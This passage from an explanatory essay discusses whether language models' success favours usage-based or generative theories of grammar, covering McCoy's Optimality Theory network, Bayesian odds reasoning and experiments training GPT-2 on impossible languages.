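McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, accepts that standard models have much in common with usage-based theories but argues that they are equally compatible with generative ones. He and his colleagues had already shown this by building a model based on Optimality Theory, a generative framework in which all languages share the same constraints but rank them differently. They trained a neural network on many artificial languages that fit the theory's account of which syllables a language allows, so that it came to expect such languages. It could then learn a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, whereas standard networks needed 20,000. It also handled words longer than any it had been trained on.

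The network was not purely generative either. It needed far more data to learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but it did eventually learn them. McCoy suggests that one could describe the same system as graded at the network level and discrete at the more abstract level of the theory. He also thinks existing language models may have acquired formal structure without anyone intending it, perhaps from computer code in their training text.

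The demonstration is a proof of concept, like Futrell and Mahowald's. It shows that a neural network can contain generative biases when researchers build them in, but not that ChatGPT or children have them.

Futrell and Mahowald think that the success of language models should shift belief somewhat towards the distributional side, without proving either theory right. A researcher who worked on neural networks in the 1980s could look at today's models and say that the approach had always been promising. A generative linguist could not make the same claim for generative theory, because the models did not grow out of it. Futrell and Mahowald would still consider it "a striking victory for generativism" if the models turned out to have learned generative structures on their own.

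Whether it should depends on how strongly each theory led people to expect the result. In terms of probability,

new odds = old odds × P(result | usage-based theory) / P(result | generative theory)

Evidence that is compatible with both theories can still favour one of them, provided that one made it more likely. Suppose that in 2015 a usage-based linguist gave a 30% chance that next-word prediction would produce fluent grammar, and a generative linguist who thought it impossible without built-in structure gave 3%. The result should then shift the odds tenfold. (The figures are invented.)

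Another generative linguist might have claimed only that children need innate knowledge because they hear so little. That view implies nothing about whether a program that receives trillions of words can learn grammar. Its holder might also have given the models a 30% chance of success, in which case their success leaves the odds unchanged. Goldberg had expected text-only models to fail, because her theory stresses intentions and surroundings, and a theory deserves less credit for a success that its supporters did not expect. The models are therefore strong evidence against the claim that grammar cannot be learned without built-in rules, but weak evidence about how children learn it.

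Languages that no human community could have may provide clearer evidence. In 2024 Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it. One version shuffled the words by a fixed but complicated rule, and another placed an agreement marker exactly four tokens away from the verb. The model learned real English faster. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell object that it learned several of the altered languages almost as easily, and that only those with shuffled words were very difficult. They conclude that the models lack the human bias against impossible languages. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder than English, and that people in one experiment learned an "impossible" variant of Italian about as well as the real language. If people can learn such languages too, a model's ability to learn them does little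 to distinguish it from people.

Small training sets would provide a better test, because the theories make different predictions about them. If innate structure lets children learn from so little speech, a network that starts with such structure should approach their performance when trained on as much speech as a child hears, and an otherwise identical network without it should not. The results so far favour neither side clearly. Futrell and Mahowald report that networks that build sentences as trees need somewhat less data but remain far behind children. McCoy and Griffiths used the method applied to syllables to transfer biases for formal structures to language models, but Bowers disputes that this made the models much more efficient. Usage-based linguists also have no model that learns as much as a child from as little speech.
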